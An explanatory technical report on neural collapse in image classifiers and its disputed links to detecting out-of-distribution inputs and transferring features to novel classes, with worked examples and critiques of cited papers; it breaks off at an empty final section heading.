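# Feature collapse and the tension between detecting unfamiliar inputs and generalizing to them

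## What do feature collapse, out-of-distribution detection and out-of-distribution generalization mean?

Neural collapse is a pattern in the internal representations of neural networks that classify inputs. Late in training, the representations of each class's training images converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

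Other researchers have since linked collapse to two problems that arise when a network receives inputs unlike its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging such inputs as unfamiliar, and OOD generalization means still handling them well. Some hold that collapse makes detection easier and generalization harder. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the definitions of "feature collapse" and "OOD generalization", because both terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

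### Layers, features and the classifier head

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is called the input's *feature* at that layer. In a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the last feature has 512 numbers, so each image becomes a point in 512-dimensional space.

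The final layer is the *classifier head*. It has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$. For an image with feature $h$, it computes one number per class, called the logit, $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

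Training lowers a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training image correctly, since a probability of 0.98 can still rise to 0.999. Engineers therefore often keep training long after that point. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. They trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven image datasets, and recorded the last-layer features of the training images during this phase. The features developed much the same geometry in every combination.

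### The four properties of neural collapse

Let $C$ be the number of classes, $\mu_c$ the mean feature of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. Papyan and colleagues divide collapse into four properties, numbered NC1 to NC4.

NC1 is the shrinking of the spread within classes. Two covariance matrices go into its measurement. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all images, and it records how far features stray from their own class mean. The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ is the average of $(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$ over the classes, and it records how far apart the class means lie. The measure compares them:

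$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an ordinary inverse because $\Sigma_B$ usually has none. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

For example, suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, and each feature is a single number. Cats average +1, dogs average −1, and the variance within each class is $\sigma^2$. The global mean is 0, so $\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{2}(1^2 + (-1)^2) = 1$. Since $\Sigma_W = \sigma^2$ and $C = 2$, NC1 $= \sigma^2/2$. At $\sigma = 1$, NC1 is 0.5 and the classes overlap. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the cats fall on the dogs' side of zero. At $\sigma = 0.1$, NC1 is 0.005 and each class is a tight cluster far from the other. Multiplying every feature by ten leaves NC1 unchanged, because both covariances grow by the same factor.

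NC1 also excludes variation within classes in directions where the class means don't differ. Suppose each animal has a second number that averages zero for both cats and dogs but varies a lot from one animal to the next. $\Sigma_B$ is zero in that direction, so its pseudo-inverse is zero there too, and NC1 stays at $\sigma^2/2$ however large the new variation is. In general, the centred means of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ directions, and NC1 measures spread only within those. With 100 classes and features of 512 numbers, it excludes at least 413 directions.

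NC2 concerns the arrangement of the class means. Measured from the global mean, they approach equal length, with the same angle between every pair, and that angle is as wide as it can be. Mathematicians call this arrangement a *simplex equiangular tight frame*, or simplex ETF. Two classes point in opposite directions, three sit at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The standard version takes its $C$ vectors from the columns of

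$$M^\star = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbb{1}\mathbb{1}^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbb{1}$ a column of ones. Rotating or rescaling the whole set gives another simplex ETF. The cosine between any two of its vectors is $-1/(C-1)$, and no wider common angle is possible. To see this, add up $C$ unit vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal $q$. The squared length of the sum is $C + C(C-1)q$, which cannot be negative, so $q$ cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. With 100 classes the angle comes to about 90.6 degrees, so the class means are close to perpendicular.

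NC3 is the alignment of the classifier head with the features: each weight vector $w_c$ comes to point the same way as the centred class mean $\mu_c - \mu_G$. NC4 is the result of all this for predictions. The head ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. The reasoning is short. The squared distance from $h$ to $\mu_c$ equals

$$\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\, h-\mu_G\rangle + \lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$$

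The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest middle product, which under NC3 equals the logit up to scale. Papyan and colleagues prove a version of this: if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best linear classifier on those features must also satisfy NC3 and NC4.

Later papers usually boil each property down to one number. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, use the NC1 formula above together with these:

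$$\mathrm{NC2} = \left\lVert \frac{WW^\top}{\lVert WW^\top\rVert_F} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbb{1}\mathbb{1}^\top\right)\right\rVert_F$$

$$\mathrm{NC3} = \left\lVert \frac{WZ}{\lVert WZ\rVert_F} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbb{1}\mathbb{1}^\top\right)\right\rVert_F, \qquad \mathrm{NC4} = \lVert b + W\mu_G\rVert_2$$

Here $W$ stacks the weight vectors, $b$ stacks the biases, $Z$ holds the centred class means, and the subscript $F$ marks the square root of the sum of squared entries. All three measures are zero under perfect collapse. Their NC2 uses only the weights of the head, whereas Papyan and colleagues also used the class means, so the two papers' NC2 values are not interchangeable. Their NC4 is zero when the biases only recentre the features on the global mean. NC1 needs only features and labels, so researchers can compute it at any layer. Most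 of the later argument depends on NC1.

Papyan and colleagues computed the class means and covariances for all of these numbers from training images, and collapse there need not carry over to new images of the same classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example, labeled "Failure of Test Collapse", of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

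### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID) data are of the same kind and classes as the network's training data. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, accepts the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold, and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Many detectors add a score to an already trained network without changing how it is trained. Four such scores recur in the literature.

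The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It is a poor measure of confidence by itself. In their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned its predicted class an average probability of 91% when given random noise. The score still ranks inputs passably, because real digits tended to score even higher.

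The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the size of the logits $f_k(x)$ as well as the gaps between them:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp f_k(x)$$

ID inputs should score high. The sign is confusing because Liu and colleagues define the *energy* as the negative of this sum, then threshold the negative energy, which gives the formula above. Harun and colleagues print the score with a minus sign in front, but they accept high scores as ID, which is consistent only with the version without the minus sign.

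Adding the same constant to every logit raises the energy score by that constant but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of (10, 0) and (3, −7) give identical probabilities but energy scores of about 10 and 3. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number from outside the training data had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

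The Mahalanobis score works on features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the distance to the closest class mean, measured in units of the spread within classes:

$$S(x) = \max_c\; -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

All classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, which equals the $\Sigma_W$ in NC1 when the classes have equal numbers of images.

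In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) propose a nearest-neighbour score that does not assume each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. They scale every feature vector to unit length, find the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training feature, and use the negative of that distance as the score. For CIFAR-10 they set $k$ to 50.

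Researchers usually compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which can be set without OOD data. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold also accepts. For example, with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar test images, the threshold is set so that 9,500 familiar images pass. If 3,000 unfamiliar images also pass, FPR95 is 30%.

A lower FPR95 is better, and a detector that assigns scores at random has an FPR95 of 95%. Random scores have the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar images, so a threshold that passes 95% of the familiar ones also passes 95% of the unfamiliar ones. An FPR95 of 90% is therefore barely better than guessing. Some papers also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD input. For AUROC, chance is 50% and higher is better.

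The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of network. In 2022 Sun and colleagues applied all four scores to the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five OOD datasets, FPR95 was 58% for maximum softmax probability, 38% for energy, 38% for the Mahalanobis score and 29% for nearest neighbours. Results also varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 6% on one set of scene photographs (iSUN) and 84% on another (Places365). So when a paper changes a network's features and FPR95 drops, a different score on the same features might not show the improvement.

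### Two things called OOD generalization

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways inputs can differ from the training data: semantic shift, where the classes are new, and covariate shift, where the classes are the same but the images look different. "OOD generalization" can refer to handling either.

*Novel-class transfer* means reusing a network's features to classify classes it was not trained on. For example, you could train a network on 100 everyday categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and use its features to tell 102 species of flower apart. The original classifier head has no output for any flower, so you have to train a new classifier on labelled examples of the flowers.

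*Covariate-shift generalization* means classifying the original classes correctly when the images change in style, quality or setting. A network that learned dogs from photographs should still label a charcoal sketch of a dog as a dog. The network keeps its original classifier head and gets no new labels.

The two kinds of generalization also relate to detection differently. Yang and colleagues note that detection mostly targets semantic shift, and that a model facing both kinds of shift should detect the new classes while staying robust to the changed appearance. The detector should therefore accept the sketch of the dog and flag the flower. A conflict between detection and covariate-shift generalization would be over how to treat two different groups of inputs. In novel-class transfer, the network should first flag the flower as unfamiliar and then help to classify that same flower. Harun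 and colleagues have in mind a system like this, which keeps meeting new concepts and has to learn them, and they test detection and transfer on the same images.

Papers on the tension differ in whether they measure novel-class transfer or generalization under covariate shift, and a finding about one does not settle the other. Harun and colleagues measure novel-class transfer, and they point out that earlier work on detection and generalization together used covariate shift. The dataset does not always show which kind a paper measures. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, which sounds like covariate shift, but Harun and colleagues train a new classifier on its 200 classes and count the result as transfer.

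Plain "generalization", unlike out-of-distribution generalization, means accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images. Papyan and colleagues used it in this sense when they listed better generalization among the benefits of collapse. In their 2020 experiments, test accuracy rose between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network. The median gain was about 0.35 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because they picked each network's learning rate by its test error in the last epoch, which favors that epoch in the comparison. Even if collapse does improve accuracy on familiar kinds of images, it could still harm transfer to new classes.

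### Linear probes and effective rank

The standard test for novel-class transfer is the *linear probe*. Researchers freeze the network, run labelled images of the new classes through it, collect the features at some layer, and use them to train a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the feature values. The probe's error on held-out images indicates how much information about the new classes a linear classifier can extract from that layer's features. A high error may mean that the information is gone, or that only a more complicated classifier could extract it.

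*Effective rank* is a measure that needs no labels. It estimates how many independent directions a set of features really uses. Ordinary rank counts a direction even if the features barely vary along it, so effective rank weights directions by size. Harun and colleagues use a version called RankMe. It takes the singular values $s_k$ of the matrix of features, which give the extent of the features along each direction, converts them into shares $p_k = s_k / \sum_j s_j$, and computes

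$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Two directions with equal shares give exactly 2. Shares of 99% and 1% give about 1.06, though the ordinary rank is still 2.

Collapse tends to lower effective rank. If every feature sat exactly on its class mean, the features could span no more than $C$ directions, however many numbers each one has. But effective rank can stay high even when NC1 is low. In the cats and dogs example with the extra number, if the first number has $\sigma = 0.1$ and the second has a variance of 1, NC1 is 0.005, which is strong collapse, yet the effective rank is almost exactly 2, the maximum for two numbers.

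### Two events called feature collapse

Harun and colleagues use "feature collapse" to mean NC1, the tightening of each class's features around their mean. In research on uncertainty estimation, which studies how to tell when a network's predictions are unreliable, the same phrase often means that unfamiliar inputs receive the same features as familiar ones. This report uses *feature overlap* for the second meaning.

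Tight class clusters and the overlap of unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones are different things, and one can happen without the other. Suppose a feature packs cats tightly around +1 and dogs around −1. A picture of a truck might land at 0, far from both clusters, where it is easy to detect. It might also land at +1 among the cats, and then no score that depends on that feature alone can pick it out. NC1 is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include trucks. If the clusters were loose, the truck could still land either among them or away from them. The claim "feature collapse hurts OOD detection" can therefore be true in the uncertainty literature's sense of feature collapse without settling whether tight class clusters hurt detection.

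### The claim

Harun and colleagues claim that the more strongly a layer's features collapse (the lower their NC1), the better that layer works for OOD detection and the worse it works for OOD generalization. By OOD generalization they mean transfer to novel classes. They base the claim on comparisons between layers of networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and they take this to suggest that one feature space cannot do both jobs well.

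## Why can tight class clusters make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect?

A simple geometric argument supports the part of Harun and colleagues' claim that concerns detection. Many detectors accept an input as familiar if its features are close to those of familiar images. When each class's features form a tighter cluster, the accepted region shrinks, and fewer unfamiliar inputs fall inside it by chance.

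### The argument in one dimension

The previous section's example represents each cat or dog by one number, normally distributed around +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for both. The detector's score is the negative distance to the closer class mean. In one dimension, this ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis score does.

A normally distributed number lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so to accept 95% of the cats and dogs, the detector has to accept everything within about $1.96\sigma$ of +1 or −1. These two intervals are each about $3.92\sigma$ wide.

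Now show the network photographs of trucks, and suppose their features spread evenly between −3 and 3. The share of trucks that the detector accepts is the share of that range which the two intervals cover:

$$\mathrm{FPR95} \approx \frac{2 \times 3.92\,\sigma}{6} \approx 1.31\,\sigma$$

At $\sigma = 0.4$ the intervals run from about 0.22 to 1.78 and from −1.78 to −0.22, and the detector accepts about 52% of the trucks. At $\sigma = 0.1$ they run from about 0.80 to 1.20 and from −1.20 to −0.80, and it accepts about 13%. The trucks' features are the same in both cases, and only the threshold changes.

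The formula holds for $\sigma$ up to about 0.5, while the two intervals stay apart. Since NC1 is $\sigma^2/2$ in this example, FPR95 is about $1.85\sqrt{\mathrm{NC1}}$. Cutting NC1 to a quarter of its value therefore halves the share of trucks mistaken for familiar inputs.

Tightening the clusters has a larger effect when there are more classes, because the clusters then extend in more directions. The means of ten classes span at most nine directions, and halving the spread in all nine divides the volume of each cluster by $2^9 = 512$. Real unfamiliar features don't fill the space evenly, so FPR95 is unlikely to fall by nearly that much.

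The gain also depends on the score. Suppose the head's two weight vectors have equal lengths, opposite directions and no biases, as they would under collapse. Then both the maximum softmax probability and the energy score rise steadily as a feature moves away from zero, so a truck at 3 gets a more familiar score than a typical cat at 1. A threshold that accepts 95% of the cats and dogs also accepts everything further than about $1 - 1.645\sigma$ from zero, including about 89% of the trucks at $\sigma = 0.4$ and 72% at $\sigma = 0.1$. Tightening the clusters still helps these scores, but much less than it helps a score based on distance to the clusters.

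### What the argument takes for granted

The threshold has to accept 95% of new images of familiar classes, so these images must form tight clusters too. If the training features have $\sigma = 0.1$ but the features of new cat and dog photographs have $\sigma = 0.4$, the distance score again accepts 52% of the trucks. As noted in the previous section, collapse on training images does not always carry over to new ones.

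The larger assumption is that unfamiliar inputs do not also collapse onto the class means. Suppose half the trucks land in the cat cluster and half in the dog cluster, with the same spread as the cats and dogs. Truck features then have the same distribution as familiar ones, so FPR95 is 95% for any $\sigma$, as it is for random scores. If every truck landed exactly on a class mean, the detector would accept all of them.

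Real cases probably lie between these two. If a share $p$ of the trucks collapses into the clusters while the rest stay spread out, FPR95 is about $0.95p + 1.31\sigma(1-p)$. With $p = 0.3$, tightening from $\sigma = 0.4$ to $\sigma = 0.1$ lowers FPR95 from about 65% to 38%, but further tightening can't take it below 28.5%. This floor comes from feature overlap, which NC1 doesn't measure. Some training methods also pull features together without helping detection. Logit normalization, which rescales the logits during training, drives features towards a single point at the origin and disables some detectors, according to *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025).

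### Where unfamiliar inputs land

*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) gives a reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to stay away from the class means. By a theorem, NC1 and NC3 together imply that training turns the centred feature $h - \mu_G$ of a familiar image towards the weight vector $w_c$ of its class. The network never trains on images of unfamiliar classes, so Liu and Qin hypothesize that the features of these images line up less well with the weight vectors, and they test this hypothesis.

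They followed a ResNet-18 through its training on CIFAR-10, with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the unfamiliar data. On average the CIFAR-10 features pointed more nearly along the weight vector of the predicted class than the SVHN features did. Their detector scores each input by

$$\cos(w_c,\, h-\mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, and adds a term that grows with the size of the feature. At epoch 50, well before full collapse, it reached an AUROC of 94.4%, against 91.3% for the maximum softmax probability. Both numbers describe the same network, so they are evidence that a detector can exploit partial collapse and say nothing about whether more collapse would raise them. Liu and Qin do write that the angle part of their score depends on how strongly the familiar features cluster, and that weaker clustering in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet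 is why they added the size term. That hints at a benefit from tighter clusters, although a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network differ in much else besides.

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim, that unfamiliar data become perpendicular to the familiar class means as training goes on. They call this fifth property NC5. They measured the cosine between the mean feature of a whole OOD dataset and each familiar class mean. The average size of these cosines tended towards zero during training in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-10.

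The premise of the geometric argument would hold if every unfamiliar feature behaved like that, but the mean can be perpendicular to the class means even when the individual features are not. Suppose each animal and truck has a second number, with the cats at (1, 0), the dogs at (−1, 0), half the trucks at (1, 0.1) and the other half at (−1, 0.1). The mean truck is at (0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to both class means, yet every truck is close to the cats or the dogs. Ben Ammar and colleagues note that their theorem covers the OOD mean and not each OOD input.

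Their score measures how much of a feature lies in the directions that familiar features use. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training features vary most. They then project the new feature onto those directions and divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole feature. A feature with length 3 inside those directions and 4 outside has total length 5 and scores 0.6. For vision transformers, they also multiply by the largest logit. On a vision transformer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 27.5%, against 29.5% for the best of the twelve existing scores they compared it with.

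That comparison is again between scores on one network. It shows that the geometry of a trained classifier contains usable information, though the improvement over the next best score is modest. The geometry helps less on some data. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the score had an FPR95 of 85.7%, slightly worse than the 83.1% of the maximum softmax probability, and both are close to guessing.

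Unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones are hard to detect. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BootOOD* that this is because such inputs may land between the directions of the familiar classes rather than at right angles to them. Their method trains a classifier until it approaches collapse, makes artificial outliers by blending the features of two classes, and trains the network to place these blends nearer the centre than real familiar features. Near collapse, the familiar features form tight clusters and have nearly equal lengths, which provides a reference radius for this step. The paper doesn't compare weaker with stronger collapse, so it adds little evidence on whether more collapse helps.

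Another option is to train the premise into the network. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by fine-tuning a classifier with an extra set of OOD images. For each of these images they take the feature $z$, scaled to unit length, and add the penalty

$$L_{\mathrm{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \left| z^\top w_i \right|$$

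with the weight vectors also scaled to unit length. The penalty is zero when $z$ is perpendicular to every weight vector. There is usually room for this: in a ResNet-18 with 100 classes, the weight vectors span at most 100 of the 512 directions. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method reached an average FPR95 of 29.6%, 8.2 points lower than outlier exposure, an older method that uses extra OOD images only to make the network's predictions on them less confident.

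Wu and colleagues also noticed that after outlier exposure alone, the features of unseen SVHN images moved away from the CIFAR-10 features but stayed in almost the same subspace. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar features move at right angles to familiar ones on their own, at least in networks fine-tuned this way.

Wu and colleagues add a second loss term that pulls each familiar feature towards the weight vector of its class. This strengthens collapse, and they report that it improves detection further. Adding this term comes closer to testing whether tighter clusters help than a new score does. However, the setting is special because another term pushes outliers away at the same time.

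### Does more collapse give better detection?

A proper test would vary the degree of collapse and keep the detector fixed. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) came closest to this in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used L2 normalization, which scales each last-layer feature to length 1, so the head can tell classes apart only by direction. They argue that removing differences in length from the first epoch makes the class means spread to equal angles faster and speeds up the rest of collapse.

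The preprint *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) builds on Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, an existing method that fits a normal distribution to the training features of each class and scores a new input by how probable its feature is under the mixture of these distributions. This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis score, so the geometric argument should apply to it too. Haas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, with 15 random initializations for each setting. The "L2 regularization" in the preprint is not the penalty on large weights that the term usually refers to.

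Normalization greatly increased collapse. After 60 epochs, the ResNet-18 networks had an average NC1 of 2.69 without it and 0.17 with it. The measure of unequal angles between class means fell from 0.111 to 0.014, and the NC3 measure from 0.260 to 0.039. Nearly all the measures showed more collapse after 60 epochs with normalization than after 350 epochs without it.

The AUROC results, in percent, were as follows. The last column is accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself.

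| Network and training | SVHN, mean | SVHN, worst of 15 | CIFAR-100, mean | Tiny ImageNet, mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 350 epochs | 91.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs | 91.2 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-18, 60 epochs, normalized | 93.8 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, 350 epochs | 95.5 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 94.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
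| ResNet-50, 100 epochs, normalized | 94.5 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 94.1 |

The normalized networks matched or beat the long-trained ones on average in five of six comparisons, with 17% of the training time for ResNet-18 and 29% for ResNet-50. The worst initialization improved most, with the weakest ResNet-18 on SVHN rising from 87.7% to 92.4%. The best ResNet-50 fell from 98.7% to 95.5%, so normalization mainly made the ResNet-50 results more uniform.

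Normalization also raised accuracy at equal training time, by almost three points for ResNet-18, and removed feature length from the score. Either change could have improved detection without tighter clusters, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of collapse.

Haas and colleagues compared how unequal the angles between class means were with AUROC at every tenth epoch, using the ResNet-18 networks without normalization. Over all 350 epochs the correlation was −0.894, which means that detection tended to improve as the angles became more equal. But this may partly reflect early training, when almost everything about a network improves. From epoch 150 to 350 there was no correlation, and they observed that detection can decline as collapse proceeds near the end.

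The second experiment was an intervention in which the same 15 networks continued training from epoch 50 for 20 more epochs in two ways. The control group kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss, while the other group trained only on the sum of the collapse measures. After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 points in the group that trained on collapse and 0.8 points in the control group, whose average gain never exceeded 1.7 points. After about five epochs, nearly all the networks that trained on collapse had fallen below their peak AUROC, though their features kept collapsing. Accuracy and cross-entropy stayed roughly steady, so a failing classifier doesn't explain the drop. The comparison is imperfect because the group that trained on collapse used batches of 2,048 images, and the preprint gives 1,024 for all other runs.

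Ben Ammar and colleagues cite this work as showing that collapsed networks detect unfamiliar inputs better, while other papers cite it as showing that collapse harms detection. The first reading is closer, but it is incomplete. Pushing networks towards collapse helped those that had not yet collapsed much, but pushing for longer undid part of the gain. Haas and colleagues found that no measure of collapse, alone or in total, directly tracked AUROC in the intervention, and they left the mechanism to future work. One guess that would fit the geometry is that the SVHN features drifted towards the class means.

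The view that collapse harms detection fits a follow-up by the same three researchers much better. In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) write that the earlier paper suggested a connection to collapse but that "the connection is not clear". They then argue that collapse under cross-entropy makes features nearly equal in length for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, which removes a signal that could help tell them apart. In their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the average feature length was almost the same for CIFAR-10 test images, house numbers, scrambled images and pure noise.

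This is in tension with Liu and Qin, who use collapse to explain why familiar features lie further from the origin than unfamiliar ones. The two accounts differ mostly on the size of the effect, since Haas and colleagues also found that, in ordinary networks, feature length separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs somewhat better than chance, though still poorly.

L2 normalization during training restores the signal if the detector reads a feature's length before normalization. The loss then depends only on the feature's direction, so its gradient is perpendicular to the feature, and a perpendicular step makes a vector longer. For example, a feature of length 10 that moves sideways by 1 ends up with length $\sqrt{101}$, about 10.05. Features that training moves a lot therefore grow long, and Haas and colleagues suggest that these belong to images with common, familiar patterns. Using length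 alone, a ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs reached an AUROC of 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. The harm in this second paper thus concerns features of equal length, and doesn't contradict the argument that tight clusters help a detector that measures distance to them.

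## When does collapse make detection worse?

Tight class clusters help a detector only if unfamiliar inputs land outside them, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't ensure that they do. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. A classifier can ignore any difference between images that doesn't help separate its training classes, and this may be the difference that marks an input as unfamiliar. The features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs then overlap.

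For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second measures how much bare metal the image shows and is 0 for every cat and dog. The network can classify cats and dogs perfectly using only the first number, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, shrinks any weight on the second towards zero. A truck at (1, 5) then gets the feature 1, the same as a cat, although the two inputs are far apart.

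The remedy is to tie distances between features to distances between inputs. In the 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input close to a set size, so the output has to respond when the input changes. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), they build the constraint into the network instead. They want the feature map $f$ to satisfy, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

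$$L_1 \lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound prevents overlap. The truck and the cat are 5 apart as inputs, so with $L_1 = 0.2$ their features would have to be at least 1 apart. Residual networks can meet such a bound because each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, the block's output distances lie between $1-c$ and $1+c$ times its input distances. Spectral normalization enforces this limit on $g$ by scaling down weight matrices that stretch distances too much.

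This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, the lower bound is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The guarantee also can't hold for all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a ResNet-18 feature has 512, so some different images must get the same feature. The lower bound also conflicts with neural collapse, because it requires two different photographs of cats to have different features, so NC1 can't reach zero.

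### Training on one kind of image

Hong Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that overlap is most severe when all the training images come from a single domain, meaning one kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. (Hong Yang's group did not write the 2021 survey that distinguished semantic from covariate shift.) The images share a look that any person would notice, but because every class has it, it doesn't help predict the label, and training doesn't push the network to represent it. Yang and colleagues call the resulting loss of information domain-sensitivity collapse.

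A linear model illustrates the mechanism. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, $a$ is a fixed direction, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The feature is $Ax$, and training minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of $A$ and of the classifier's weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ raises the penalty without lowering the loss, so the best $A$ has no such part. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and both inputs get the same feature.

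The argument also requires the variation in $s$ along $a$ to be unrelated to the variation perpendicular to it. Otherwise, some sensitivity to the perpendicular directions would help the network cancel noise along $a$.

For deep networks, Yang and colleagues split each feature into two parts. Let $P$ be the projection onto the *class subspace*, which consists of the directions in which familiar features vary most. There are about $C-1$ of these. Then

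$$h = Ph + P_\perp h, \qquad P_\perp = I - P$$

and the second part, the residual, is everything outside the class subspace. Under NC3 each of the head's weight vectors points along a centred class mean, so it lies inside the class subspace. Adding any vector $v$ from outside leaves every logit unchanged, because $\langle w_c, v\rangle = 0$. The maximum softmax probability and the energy score thus can't register anything in the residual, however large it is.

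Distance scores do use the residual, and the main theorem concerns these. Let $S$ be the nearest-neighbour distance. The theorem bounds the gap between its distribution on ID inputs and its distribution on OOD inputs:

$$W_1\big(S_{\mathrm{ID}},\, S_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the scores of one group must move to match the distribution of the other. The theorem assumes that familiar and unfamiliar features differ mainly in directions where familiar features vary little, and that the two groups look alike inside the class subspace, up to a small discrepancy $\varepsilon$. It also assumes that the residual has average squared length at most $\tau^2$. The theorem states this last condition only for familiar inputs, but the proof also needs it for unfamiliar ones.

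These assumptions come close to assuming the conclusion. If unfamiliar features resemble familiar ones inside the class subspace and have almost no component outside it, distances can hardly separate them. The proof also has a slip, because the term $4\tau^2$ comes from a bound on squared distances, but the score is an ordinary distance. For that score, the same steps give a term of about $2\tau$, which at $\tau = 0.1$ is 0.2 instead of 0.04. Yang and colleagues describe the bound as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that it is tight, so the theorem matters less than whether trained networks meet its assumptions.

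### The evidence from eight datasets

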